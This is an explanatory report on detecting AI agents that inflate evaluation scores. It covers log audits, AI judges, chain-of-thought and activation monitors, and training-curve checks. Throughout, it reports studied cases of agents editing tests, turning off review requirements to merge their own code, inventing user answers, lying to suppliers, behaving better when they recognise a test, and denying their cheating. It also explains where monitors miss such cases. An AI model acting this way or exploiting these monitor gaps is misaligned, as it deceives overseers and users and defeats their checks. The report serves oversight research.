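A retest would confirm the improvement made by the agent that deletes another team's files, because its repairs work. That result could make the overseer more confident in releasing a harmful system.

A retest can still help if the overseer suspects a particular harmful method and blocks it. Suppose the overseer makes the other team's files read-only and runs the agent again. If its pass rate falls to 70%, the gain depended on deleting those files, whereas if it stays at 90%, the agent can do the job without the damage. But the overseer can't detect the deletions from the score, so they need some other reason to suspect them.

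### Systems that recognize a test

Retesting also relies on the system behaving as it normally would. Chicago's staff told pupils that the retest didn't count, and the randomly chosen classes gave some idea of how much that mattered. An AI model may detect that it is being tested without being told.

Snorkel AI's *Adapting Senior SWE-Bench for more benchmark-aware models* (2026) describes how Claude Fable 5, working on a coding benchmark, noticed that its task looked like a real change to Immich, an open-source project, and checked whether it had network access to look up the actual solution. The benchmark deliberately allows internet access, and fewer than 1% of runs in its first results had shown signs of reward hacking. Snorkel AI added restrictions after seeing how much more benchmark-aware Fable 5 was, but acknowledges that no benchmark is entirely free of clues.

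According to a finding from November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7% when a line said that the environment was a benchmark. An overseer who relied on the version with that line would have underestimated the cheating almost fivefold.

If an agent inflated its original score but behaves honestly when it recognizes a retest, its score will fall and the overseer will discover the inflated gain. A retest is more likely to miss harmful behavior, because an agent that deletes files at work may leave them alone when it is obviously being tested. If the agent recognizes both the original evaluation and the retest, the two scores may agree even though it behaves differently in deployment.

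Overseers can reduce the problem by building retests from recent real work and by running some of the same tasks with and without a label. The difference in results shows how strongly the model reacts to that label, but not whether the model has detected other clues in the unlabeled version.

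## Checking logs of what the system did

To learn how an agent earned its original score, the overseer can read the log of that run, since a retest shows only what the agent does the second time. Researchers call the full record of one run a *trajectory*. For the coding agent, it would contain the bug report, every command the agent ran, the output of each command, every edit to a file, and the final message to the user. It may also contain the reasoning the model wrote along the way, which is harder to interpret than the actions.

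Versions of a system with the same score can have different logs. Of the three versions of the coding agent that pass 90% of the tests, only one has an edit to the test files in its log, and only one has the deletion of another team's files. *Hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them*, a post about a benchmark for speeding up software, summarizes the problem with scores as "Tests verify outcomes, not intent." An agent has to take some action to alter a test, so a complete log must contain a trace of the exploit.

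### What to look for

The first two checks in the table look for inflated gains, the third looks for harmful ones, and the fourth can reveal either. The fourth comes last because it compares the agent's report with everything else in the log.

| What to look for | Suspicious entry | Innocent entry that looks similar |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Changes to tests or scoring code | The agent removes a check that its code fails | The agent repairs a test that was wrong |
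| 2. Access to answers | The agent searches for the published solution | The agent looks up a general technique |
| 3. Actions outside the task | The agent deletes another team's files | The agent deletes temporary files it made itself |
| 4. False final claims | The agent reports that all tests pass but never ran them | The agent reports that it couldn't run the tests |

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, an August 2026 study by Transluce, contains real examples. Transluce used an AI judge to look through 8,600 coding sessions for agents weakening checks on their own work and for "overselling", which means making the work sound more complete or better tested than it was.

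Transluce's judge treats only some edits to tests as tampering. If a test fails because its sample data lacks a field the software requires, adding the field is a repair, and the test can still catch the same bugs. Deleting the line that failed would weaken the test. The log therefore has to include each edit's content as well as the file name.

In one session, an agent finished a change in a project that required a reviewer's approval before merging. The agent turned off that requirement, merged its own code, and turned the requirement back on. The project's settings were the same before and after the run, so only the log of actions showed that the code had been merged without a review.

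The overseer can find false claims by listing the statements in the agent's final message and looking for the log entry that supports each one. In another session, the agent's tool for asking the user questions was broken and returned 16 empty answers. The agent invented the user's choices and saved them in a file for other agents to follow. A check that the agent had asked its questions would have passed, so the log also needs to include the result of each action.

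Some agents also wrote log entries that only other, independent agents were supposed to write. To keep the agent from accessing the log, the overseer can have the software that runs the agent's commands write the entries.

### Recounting success without the cheated runs

Once someone has labeled the runs, the overseer can remove the cheated ones from the score. Kouremetis, of the security company Dreadnode, did this for 22 models on 23 puzzles. In each puzzle, the agent had to break into a deliberately vulnerable system and find a hidden piece of text. The agents could search the web, where people had published solutions.

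With no instructions about cheating, the agents passed 210 of 506 attempts (41.5%). Of those passes, 78 (37.1%) involved cheating, which left 132 clean passes, or 26.1% of attempts. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both passed 19 puzzles, but GPT-5.5 had 15 clean passes and Opus 4.8 had 8.

The 26.1% figure probably understates the agents' ability. Kouremetis counted a run as cheated if the agent searched for the solution, even if the search found nothing and the agent then solved the puzzle itself. An agent that found the answer might also have solved the puzzle without it. Each model also attempted the puzzles under two sets of instructions that forbade cheating, for a total of 1,518 audited runs. With the milder instructions, the share of clean passes rose to 36.0%. Opus 4.8 went from 8 clean passes to 20, while chance could explain a difference of only about four.

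METR (2026) had the same difficulty with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is how long humans take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. Its estimate for Sol depended almost entirely on how it counted the runs where it detected cheating.

| How to count cheated runs | Success rate in Kouremetis | Time horizon in METR |
|---|---|---|
| As successes | 41.5% | Over 270 hours |
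| Leave them out | 30.8% | 71 hours |
| As failures | 26.1% | 11.3 hours |

(The 30.8% is 132 clean passes out of the 428 attempts that remain without the cheated passes.)

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it did not consider any of the three estimates a robust measure of the model's capabilities. Counting cheated runs as failures assumes that the model couldn't have done those tasks honestly. Leaving them out assumes that those tasks were like the others, and here it also left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks. The uncertainty range for the 71-hour estimate ran from 13 to 11,400 hours, and 270 hours is well beyond what METR's tasks can measure reliably. METR instead relied on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend to judge that the model wasn't far ahead of its rivals.

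Excluding runs in which a model looked up the answer can greatly understate its ability, as Cursor's audit from June 2026 shows. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain describes an AI auditor's review of 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark built from real bugs that developers have fixed. The auditor judged that in 63% of the successful runs, the model had retrieved the known fix from the web or the project's history. Removing those runs would lower the model's score from 87.1% to about 32%. But when Cursor blocked both sources and reran the benchmark, Opus 4.8 still scored 73.0%. Unless it had memorized the fixes during training, it could have written many of the fixes it looked up.

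Recounts are therefore good for showing that a score is unreliable, but a rerun with the shortcut closed gives a better estimate of ability.

### Who labeled the runs

In the Dreadnode audit, Claude Sonnet 4.6 first read every run. A program then searched the logs for suspicious patterns, and Sonnet reconsidered any run where only the program had found something. A person settled the remaining disagreements and checked a sample of the less certain verdicts. Runs with cheating that both Sonnet and the program missed would probably have been counted as clean. Sonnet was also one of the 22 models under test, and Kouremetis did not separately measure its accuracy as a judge before the audit.

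Cursor relied on a single AI auditor, and Jain reports no human check of its labels. The auditor did not see whether each run had passed, so a success could not make it more suspicious. Cursor sells a coding tool and has its own model, Composer 2.5, so it has a commercial interest in how rival models look. But it probably did not invent the result, because Composer's score fell from 74.7% to 54.0% when Cursor blocked access to the answers, a larger drop than Opus 4.8's.

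The drop in scores is also stronger evidence than the 63%, because it doesn't depend on the auditor's labels. But it's an imperfect measure of cheating, because cutting off the web can also deprive an agent of legitimate help, such as documentation.

### Rates in ordinary coding sessions

Benchmark problems have known answers, which makes it unusually easy for agents to look them up. Transluce's sessions came from real work. Most were from the dataset that Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues collected from open-source developers for *SWE-chat*, and the rest were Transluce's own. The table, from *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, gives the share of sessions with severe cases.

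| Behavior | SWE-chat sessions | Transluce's own sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Weakening a check | 1.9% of 4,990 | 0.0% of 3,671 |
| Overselling | 1.8% of 4,788 | 0.1% of 3,627 |

A rate of 1.9% is close to the 2% in the first section's example, where only about a quarter of alarms were real. But the difference between the two columns suggests that a company can't assume a published rate applies to its own agents. One user accounted for almost half of the severe cases of weakened checks, possibly because that user had written detailed rules about code review. An agent can't break a review rule in a session that has none, so the rate depends partly on how many rules users had set.

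Claude Opus 5 judged the sessions, and GPT-5.6 Sol then argued against each severe finding and could overturn it. This procedure removes false alarms but can't recover cases the first judge missed. Transluce also told the judge to call a case severe only if the transcript contained strong evidence, so the true rates may be higher.

### Profits that came from lying

Some metric gains come from harmful behavior that is visible only in the agent's actions. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs a simulated vending machine business for a year and is scored on its final bank balance. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports average results from six runs per model, along with what the company found in the models' emails, notes and reasoning.

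| Model | Final balance | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers and kept goods it was never charged for |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers, hid duplicate shipments and refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds |

In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 paid its supplier $1.35 per soda. It then told a competing supplier that it was paying $1.00, a discounted price it had requested but not received. The new supplier matched the false price. The savings were real within the simulation, so an audit of the bank balance would have found nothing wrong.

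The balance would also have been a poor guide to which model to investigate, because the highest earner, GPT-6 Astra, didn't lie. An earlier model, Claude Opus 5, had set a record of $11,182 while inventing supplier bids and ignoring complaints that should have led to refunds, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*.

Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text available to the model at the time, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up. To apply this rule to the soda price, a reviewer needs the record of the earlier purchase as well as the email.

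The suppliers were simulated, and the models had instructions to do whatever it takes to maximize their balance. A model might behave better with real suppliers and more careful instructions. The logs also don't show how much of each balance came from lying.

### Fixed rules and AI judges

A fixed rule might raise an alarm whenever the agent edits a test file or searches for the name of the benchmark. Rules take little compute, produce the same result every time, and cover every line of the log, but they can't account for context. In the Dreadnode puzzles, a rule flagged commands that read the file containing the answer. Some agents had sent such a command to the target system as part of a legitimate attack, which was what the puzzle called for. The AI judge usually distinguished these legitimate commands from the others.

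Rules also go out of date when agents change their methods. When agents had no instructions about cheating, they cheated in 167 runs, 161 of which involved web searches. Under the strictest instructions, the runs in which they searched the web for answers fell to 25, but those in which they looked for answers in the testing environment rose from 15 to 20. Rules written only for web searches would have missed many of the remaining cases.

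AI judges also have weaknesses. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) tested them on 517 coding trajectories, 268 of which contained reward hacks. Claude Opus 4.5 generated the trajectories, and three software engineers checked them. The best judge, GPT-5.2, scored 45% when it read one trajectory at a time and 63% when it read several side by side.

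The paper calls this score a "detection rate", but it isn't the share of hacks that the judge caught. It is a macro F1 score. If p is the share of alarms that are correct and r is recall, then:

F1 = 2pr / (p + r)

Macro F1 is the average of the F1 score for hacked runs and the F1 score for clean runs. With 268 hacked and 249 clean runs, a judge that never raised a false alarm would score 45% if it caught about one hack in eight, and 63% if it caught about a third. Random guessing would score about 50%. Claude Opus 4.5 came close to the first of these cases when it read runs one at a time, since all its alarms were correct but it missed most of the hacks.

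Reading runs side by side probably helps because the clean runs show the judge what ordinary work on a task looks like. The judges got much better at naming the type of hack when they read five runs instead of one, but going from five to ten helped less. They also did better when more of the runs in a group were clean. This could be a problem for an overseer whose agent cheats most of the time, since few of its runs would be clean. Adding runs that someone has already verified as clean should help.

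Deshpande and colleagues read a sample of the judges' explanations to see why the judges missed hacks. Judges often cleared a run because the user in the transcript had accepted the work, although the user hadn't noticed the hack either. They were also too lenient when the agent openly described what it had done, and they sometimes dismissed a hack as poor engineering. Judges identified test tampering much better than leaked information or misuse of tools. Rules can catch some of the hacks that judges miss, because a program can easily find a log entry showing that an answer file was opened.

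Adding more judges may not catch the hacks that were missed. The three best judges gave the same verdict 90.9% of the time, so they probably missed many of the same hacks. Kohli's nine judges also made many of the same mistakes in their labels.

### Why long logs are harder to judge

While developing the Dreadnode audit, Kouremetis found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 detected cheating well in short runs but missed more of it in transcripts of over 100 messages. The average run had about 111 messages. In some cases, the suspicious action was a single command about 200 steps into the run. A similar problem may explain why Claude's recall in ImpossibleBench was lower on large software projects than on contest problems.

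Long logs also make false alarms more likely. If a judge wrongly objects to one harmless action in 1,000, independently each time, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 5% in a run of 56 actions, the Dreadnode average, and 63% in a run of 1,000. An overseer can lower these chances by making the judge stricter about what counts as evidence, but the judge will then miss more real cases.

Splitting the log into short pieces makes each piece easier to read. But Claude Opus 5.5 wrote its false email about soda prices 13 steps after paying the real price, so a judge that saw only the email would have had no evidence that it was false. One solution is to include a list of key facts with every piece, such as prices paid, files changed and tests run. Reading runs side by side makes the length problem worse, because they all have to fit into the text the judge can process at once. Deshpande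 and colleagues compared no more than ten runs at once for this reason, even though their runs averaged only about 26 messages.

Omissions are especially hard to find in a long log. If an agent reports that its code is ready but never started a required review, no single entry is suspicious, and *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* notes that the judge has to check the whole transcript. If the overseer knows in advance which steps the task requires, a program with a fixed rule can do this better by searching for a record of the review and raising an alarm if there isn't one.

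## Reading the system's reasoning, effort and internal activity

Some entries in an agent's log are ambiguous. An edit to a test file may be a legitimate fix or a cheat, and a wrong price in an email may be a lie or a mistake. Many models write out their reasoning before they act or answer, and this *chain of thought* can sometimes show which it was. An overseer can also measure how much of that reasoning the model needed to reach its score, examine the numbers the model computes internally, or ask the model what it did.

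### When the reasoning reveals the cheating

In March 2025, OpenAI made the early case for monitoring the chain of thought. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues used GPT-4o to watch a more capable model while it trained on coding tasks. They told GPT-4o to look for signs that the agent was getting around the tests instead of writing working code. In one run, the agent wrote in its chain of thought that the tests checked only a certain function and that a genuine solution was hard, then considered how to "fudge" it by making the function always return "true".

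During training, the agent discovered two tricks that worked on nearly every task. One ended the program before all the tests had run, and the other made the testing software skip tests. A simple text search could find both afterward, so the researchers could count how many cases GPT-4o had caught.

| What GPT-4o read | Recall, early exit | Recall, skipped tests | Recall, both tricks | Share of alarms that were correct |
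|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and outputs | 40% | 80% | 60% | 81% |
| Actions, outputs and reasoning | 93% | 97% | 95% | 77% |

Adding the reasoning cut the share of missed cases from 40% to 5%, while the share of alarms that were wrong rose only slightly. The last column probably understates both monitors' accuracy, because it counts alarms about other kinds of cheating as errors. GPT-4o also flagged the skipped tests before the researchers noticed them. But when Baker and colleagues made the monitor's verdict part of the training reward, heavy training taught the agent to keep cheating without showing the intent in its reasoning.

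### When the reasoning looks innocent

Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, got much worse results even though nobody had trained their models to satisfy a monitor. They trained two copies of each of three open-weight models on the same prompts, rewarding the control copy for doing what the prompt asked and the misaligned copy for something else.

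| Task | Control copy's reward | Misaligned copy's reward | Control hack rate | Misaligned hack rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer within a word limit | Staying within the limit | Exceeding the limit | 0% | 100% |
| Score two answers that people liked equally | Scoring them equally | Favoring Google's Gemini over Anthropic's Claude | 0% | 93–100% |
| Solve a programming problem | Passing all ten tests | Passing some tests but not all | 11–15% | 59–67% |

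The control copies hacked in 5% of runs and the misaligned copies in 87%, averaged over all models and tasks. The monitor, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, read the stated aim, the prompt and the reasoning, but not the answer. It flagged only 18% of the hacking runs.

On the length task, the misaligned copies reasoned mainly about staying within the limit, then wrote answers that could be three times too long. On the programming task, the reasoning sometimes contained a draft of the program, which the monitor could check for mistakes. In other training runs, the reasoning shrank to a phrase such as "Output code". GPT-4.1 mini, a weaker monitor, did worse than Luna on these two tasks. It did almost as well as Luna on the judging task, because the reasoning there rarely mentioned a preference for Gemini.

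The contradiction between the prompt and the reward only partly explains the monitor's misses. When Yan and Hewitt removed the word limit from the prompt, the monitor still missed most of the overlong answers from two of the three models. It did better on the third because that model listed the many topics it was about to cover, which suggested a long answer.

### Describing the reward in the prompt

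The models mostly wrote about what was in their prompts, so Yan and Hewitt tried adding a description of the reward to the prompt. Their method doesn't require the developer to know what is wrong with the reward. During a first training run, they saved samples of the model's outputs with their scores. Another AI model compared outputs that had earned different rewards and wrote eight guesses about what the reward favored. Yan and Hewitt kept the guess that most improved an untrained model's score when added to its prompt.

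They then restarted training from the original model and included the description in half the runs. In each update, they treated the model's reasoning and answer as a response to the ordinary prompt, so the model learned to mention the reward even when the description was absent.

After this training, the monitor flagged 85% of hacking runs. On the programming task, one model wrote "We need to produce buggy solution". The misaligned copies still hacked in 79% of runs, so the method mainly made hacking easier to detect.

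It also caused false alarms about the control copies, especially on the judging task. The correct reward there favored an exact tie, and a model that wrote about giving a tie regardless of quality looked suspicious to the monitor. One of the paper's measures multiplies the share of the misaligned copy's runs that the monitor flags by the share of the control copy's runs that it doesn't flag. A perfect monitor scores 1, and flipping a coin scores 0.25. On the judging task, two of the three models still scored below 0.25 after the repair.

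A developer may find the description itself more useful. According to the description for the judging task, the reward favored Gemini's answers regardless of quality. Knowing this, the developer could fix the reward before training again.

Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe another repair, an extra training stage that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its own output. This stage needs neither labels nor a monitor. They tested it on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, and it helped in all three.

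### Why the two results differ

OpenAI's monitor had access to the agent's actions as well as its written reasoning. The actions explain part of its 95% recall, since recall was 60% with actions and outputs alone. But when Baker and colleagues gave the monitor only the reasoning of an agent that was learning to alter tests, recall still approached 100%.

The kind of cheating probably matters more. To get past the tests in a software project, an agent may have to work out which function the tests call and how to change it, and written reasoning helps with that. Exceeding a word limit or favoring Gemini takes almost no planning, so a model can learn to do it without writing about it.

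An experiment in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* supports this explanation. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) trained models on math problems with the correct answer in the prompt. A large AI monitor had trouble catching the cheating when the prompt gave the answer directly. When the answer appeared as a calculation, such as 3 × 3 + 3 instead of 12, the model had to work it out in writing, which left evidence for the monitor to find.

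Results from real evaluations fit this explanation less well. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, describes models that cheated on cybersecurity tasks, often without mentioning the cheating in their reasoning. Their methods ranged from simple ones, such as searching the web for a solution, to attacking systems outside the task. Claude Opus 4.7 chooses how much reasoning to write before each action, and it rarely wrote any before the actions that AISI classed as cheating. In other cases, a model considered in writing whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

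Newer models can also do more without writing anything down. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article on later AISI tests, reports that, without written working, GPT-6 Astra solved math problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. An exploit that an older model had to plan in writing may therefore leave no trace in a newer model's written reasoning.

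*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties AISI tracks to judge whether monitors can catch misbehavior are weakening, some faster than AISI expected. OpenAI's researchers reach a similar conclusion from indirect measures. Jeffrey Wang, Aiden Low and colleagues expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as developers scale them up (*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, 2026).

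### Measuring how much reasoning the score required

Wang, Joshi and colleagues also developed a way to detect cheating that the model's reasoning doesn't mention. Exploiting a loophole is often easier than doing the task. For example, a model that copies its answer from the prompt can give that answer from the start, even if it goes on to write a page of plausible working. The researchers therefore cut the reasoning short at several points, make the model answer immediately, and record how often the answer earns the reward.

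Suppose an overseer does this with two math solutions that both earned full marks, taking five answers at each cut. The table shows the share of the five answers that earn the reward at each cut.

| Reasoning kept | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest solution | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Copied answer | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The suspicion score is the area under the curve of these values. (This is a different area from the AUC used to compare monitors.) To estimate it, the overseer adds up the five values, counting the first and last at half, and multiplies by the distance between cuts:

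honest solution: 0.25 × (0 + 0 + 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.5) = 0.275

copied answer: 0.25 × (0.3 + 1.0 + 1.0 + 1.0 + 0.5) = 0.95

The alarm cutoff is the model's average area before training, when it presumably wasn't cheating. If that average were 0.35, the copied answer would set off the alarm and the honest solution would not.

The researchers trained models of up to 14 billion parameters on tasks with deliberate loopholes. In one set of math problems, the correct answer appeared in the prompt, disguised as the problem's ID number. In another, the grader accepted any negative number. Models trained with that grader wrote ordinary reasoning and then put a minus sign in front of the final answer, which made the cheating almost invisible to a monitor reading the text. When the researchers cut the reasoning short, the models already gave negative answers.

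To find out which solutions depended on the ID number, Wang, Joshi and colleagues replaced it with a wrong answer and checked whether the model then failed. They compared monitors by F1, which combines recall with the share of alarms that are correct. Measuring effort scored over 65% higher than the best reasoning monitor in math and over 30% higher in coding, where the reasoning monitor was smaller.

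In one test of a small model that had learned to use answers in its prompts, both monitoring methods did worse in coding than in math. The effort measure reached an F1 of nearly 1.0 in math and 0.6 in coding, while the reasoning monitor reached about 0.7 in math and stayed below 0.1 in coding.

The measure can also help a developer find an unknown loophole. When only about a quarter of the training problems had the answer in the prompt, the researchers sorted the solutions into two groups by area and asked an AI model what distinguished them. The model correctly identified the ID numbers. Sorting the solutions by the reasoning monitor's verdicts didn't reveal the loophole.

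Measuring effort stops working when honest solutions also need little written reasoning. On a multiple-choice question, a model may guess correctly before writing anything. A model that keeps writing long after reaching the answer will also look suspicious. If models can honestly solve 40-minute problems without written reasoning, they may pass even when their reasoning is cut off at the earliest point tested, so this measure could become less useful for the same reason as reading the chain of thought.

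Measuring effort may miss an exploit that takes a lot of work, but a model is more likely to write out its plan for such an exploit, where a reasoning monitor could find it, so there is good reason to use both methods. Measuring effort wouldn't catch the coding agent that deletes another team's files, because that agent does as much work on the repair as an honest one.

### Classifying internal activity

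A language model computes long lists of numbers, called *activations*, to produce each word. An overseer with examples of honest and cheating runs can train a classifier to distinguish them by their activations. A *linear classifier* multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the results to a constant, and converts the sum z into a probability with the same formula as the accountants' F-score. Training adjusts the weights until cheating runs tend to get high probabilities and honest runs low ones.

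Real models have thousands of activations at each layer, but two are enough to show the calculation. If their values are 2 and −1, the weights are 1.5 and 0.5, and the constant is −1, then:

z = 1.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−1) − 1 = 1.5

p = e^1.5 / (1 + e^1.5) ≈ 0.82

Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, tested this approach on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They trained one copy of each model on examples of reward hacking and another on ordinary instructions. A second network, called a sparse autoencoder, converted the copies' activations into features, only a few of which are active at a time. Linear classifiers then learned to tell from these features which copy had produced the activations. The monitor averaged the classifiers' probabilities across each answer's words and the model's last four layers,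 and raised an alarm if the average was at least 0.5.

The researchers then tested the monitor on copies it hadn't seen, whose training data contained between 5% and 90% reward hacking examples. Its F1 scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.95 when measured against GPT-4o's verdicts on the answers. When the models wrote out their reasoning, the signal was strongest early on in Meta's Llama but rose toward the end in Alibaba's Qwen, so a monitor that checked only the beginning could miss some cases.

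One weakness of this study is that its labels record which copy wrote an answer, and a copy trained to hack doesn't hack every time. The classifiers may have partly learned to recognize other effects of that training, such as a change in style. The study also used only one set of reward hacking examples, and GPT-4o's verdicts could be wrong.

In *HackTrace*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) labeled individual runs instead. They collected 173,561 attempts at programming contest problems by one small model, Qwen3-8B. An AI judge checked the final files for altered tests, hard-coded answers and similar shortcuts, and counted a shortcut whether or not it worked. Classifiers using only the model's activations reached an AUC of 0.987 on problems they hadn't seen. Adding simple features of the final files raised it to 0.997. The combined monitor caught 99% of shortcuts with a false-alarm rate of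 1%. If 2% of runs contained shortcuts, about two-thirds of its alarms would be correct.

Most of that accuracy was available without looking inside the model. The file features alone gave an AUC of 0.985. They did slightly better than the activations when the agent could edit the tests, since nearly all the cheating left altered tests behind. When the tests were read-only, the activations did better, with an AUC of 0.997 against 0.973 for the file features. The activations can also detect cheating while the agent is still writing, with an AUC of 0.949 three-quarters of the way through its final turn.

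A classifier's training labels determine what it can detect. Jiang and colleagues also trained some classifiers to recognize only successful shortcuts, and labeled failed attempts as clean. When the agent could edit the tests, these classifiers had AUCs between 0.13 and 0.65 for detecting shortcut attempts. Most of the AUCs were below 0.5, which means those classifiers tended to rate attempted cheating as less suspicious than honest work. An overseer who takes examples of cheating only from high-scoring runs could make the same mistake by labeling all other runs honest.

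The good results also come from a narrow setting. The prompts explicitly allowed shortcuts, because under a neutral prompt the model took them in only 0.9% of runs. The classifiers still worked on runs without that permission. On a different set of programming tasks, however, one version had an AUC of 0.917, while the version that had looked best in training had an AUC of only 0.634. An overseer would therefore have to retest a classifier on each new kind of task. Neither study trained its classifiers to detect harmful ways of improving a metric, such as deleting files. Customers of closed models usually can't use this method because they can't access the activations.

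### Asking the model what it did

Asking a model whether it cheated takes less work than any of these methods. AISI tried this after cybersecurity tests in which models had to find a hidden string of characters without breaking certain rules. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) gives the rates for five models over 475 runs each.

| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
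|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

These counts come from an AI monitor that read both reasoning and actions. AISI treats them as minimums because the monitor may have missed cases. In one test that AISI had accidentally made impossible to solve, a model tried to get into AISI's systems by running code on an outside service, which set off a security alert.

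When AISI asked the models about their behavior, the models didn't reliably acknowledge the cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Constantin writes that most would not admit they had done anything wrong. AISI more cautiously notes that even when models acknowledged their actions, they often described them as allowed, which could be a genuine misunderstanding of the rules.

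A model's admission that it cheated can be strong evidence if false confessions are rare, which an overseer would have to check. A denial, like the absence of an alert on changed test files, is only weak evidence that a run was honest, because a model that cheated may also deny it.

Asking the model a specific factual question, such as whether it opened a page containing the solution, may work better than asking whether it cheated, because what was allowed is open to interpretation. The overseer can check the specific answer against the log, and a false answer would itself be a reason to investigate the run.

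## Watching a training run while the reward climbs

An overseer who finds cheating in a finished run can discard its score, but cheating during training may already have changed the model. In *reinforcement learning*, the model attempts tasks many times, a grader scores each attempt, and the developer adjusts the model so that attempts with above-average scores become more likely. Suppose the coding agent makes 16 attempts to fix one bug, and each attempt scores 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they don't. Three honest repairs pass, one attempt passes by altering the tests, and 12 fail. The average is 0.25, so each passing attempt scores 0.75 above it, and training reinforces the cheat as much as each honest repair. If no honest attempt can fix the bug, training reinforces only the cheat.

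Cheating learned in training can also carry over to other tasks. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), reinforcement learning on tasks with a loophole raised Qwen3-8B's cheating rate on a different coding benchmark from 3% to 17%.

### When more training makes the model worse

Developers often train a chatbot on the score of a reward model, which predicts human ratings. Having people rate every version would cost too much, so developers can't easily tell when the score stops matching quality. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They had it label 100,000 comparisons between answers and trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then optimized a language model against one of the smaller models and tracked both scores. Both rose at first, but eventually the gold score fell while the other kept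 rising.

They found that the gold score depended on how far the language model had moved from its starting point. They measured this with the *KL divergence*. For each answer the new model writes, take the logarithm of its probability under the new model divided by its probability under the old one, then average over answers. An answer that has become eight times as likely contributes log 8, or about 2.1. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the fitted formulas are:

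picking the best of n answers: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. Roughly, α is the early rate of improvement and β is how strongly further optimization works against that improvement. The researchers chose the first formula using up to 1,000 answers per question, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

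This example of reading a reinforcement learning curve uses the illustrative values α = 1 and β = 0.4 and assumes that the training score equals d.

| d | KL divergence | Training score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.0 | 1.45 |
| 4.5 | 20 | 4.5 | 1.79 |
| 8 | 64 | 8.0 | 1.35 |
| 12 | 144 | 12.0 | 0.07 |

The gold score peaks where log d = α/β − 1, which here is 1.5, so d is about 4.5. In the experiments, d grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. The gold score would therefore peak about three-eighths of the way through this run, and a developer who watched only the training score would finish with a model hardly better than the original.

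Results on single questions are less regular than the averages. One question asked what is full of holes but still holds water. Among ten answers, the smaller reward model scored "A sponge" highest, at 0.23, and the gold model scored it at 0.48. Among 100 answers, the smaller model's top-scoring answer was about a tornado, which it scored at 0.90 and the gold model at −0.34. Among 30,000, its top-scoring answer was about a pothole, and the gold model also scored that answer highly.

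The gold model only imitates human judgment, so the experiment misses any error about what people want that both reward models share. Gao, Schulman and Hilton also warn that the formulas may not hold for models that can deliberately manipulate the reward. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) addresses how far to train, given how many human comparisons the reward model has learned from.

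### What to plot beside the reward

The KL divergence from the starting model is an obvious choice to plot because it needs no extra labels. For one training method and one reward model, it predicts fairly consistently where true performance will peak. But reinforcement learning moved the model much further than picking the best of n answers did for a similar gain, so a safe limit for one method is wrong for another. A small change can also matter a great deal while barely raising the KL divergence, as when an agent learns to add one line that skips the tests.

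Output length is even easier to measure, and it often reveals a reward model that favors long answers. But *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that a length correction did not stop overoptimization and might even have made it worse. Output can also grow longer because an honest agent has learned to take on longer tasks.

Scoring the agent with held-out tests or graders can directly expose an inflated reward gain. By the end of one set of training runs by Jiang and colleagues, agents passed the visible tests on 90–100% of problems but the full set of tests on 1.7%. For work without exact tests, the held-out grader is usually another model, which may have the same blind spots as the training grader. Plotting disagreement among several graders has the same weakness.

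The most direct measure is the share of sampled attempts that contain cheating, but it is unreliable when cheating is rare. If 1,000 sampled attempts contain no cheating, the true rate could still be 0.3%. At that rate, a training run of 100,000 attempts would contain about 300 cheats, and training could reinforce every successful one.

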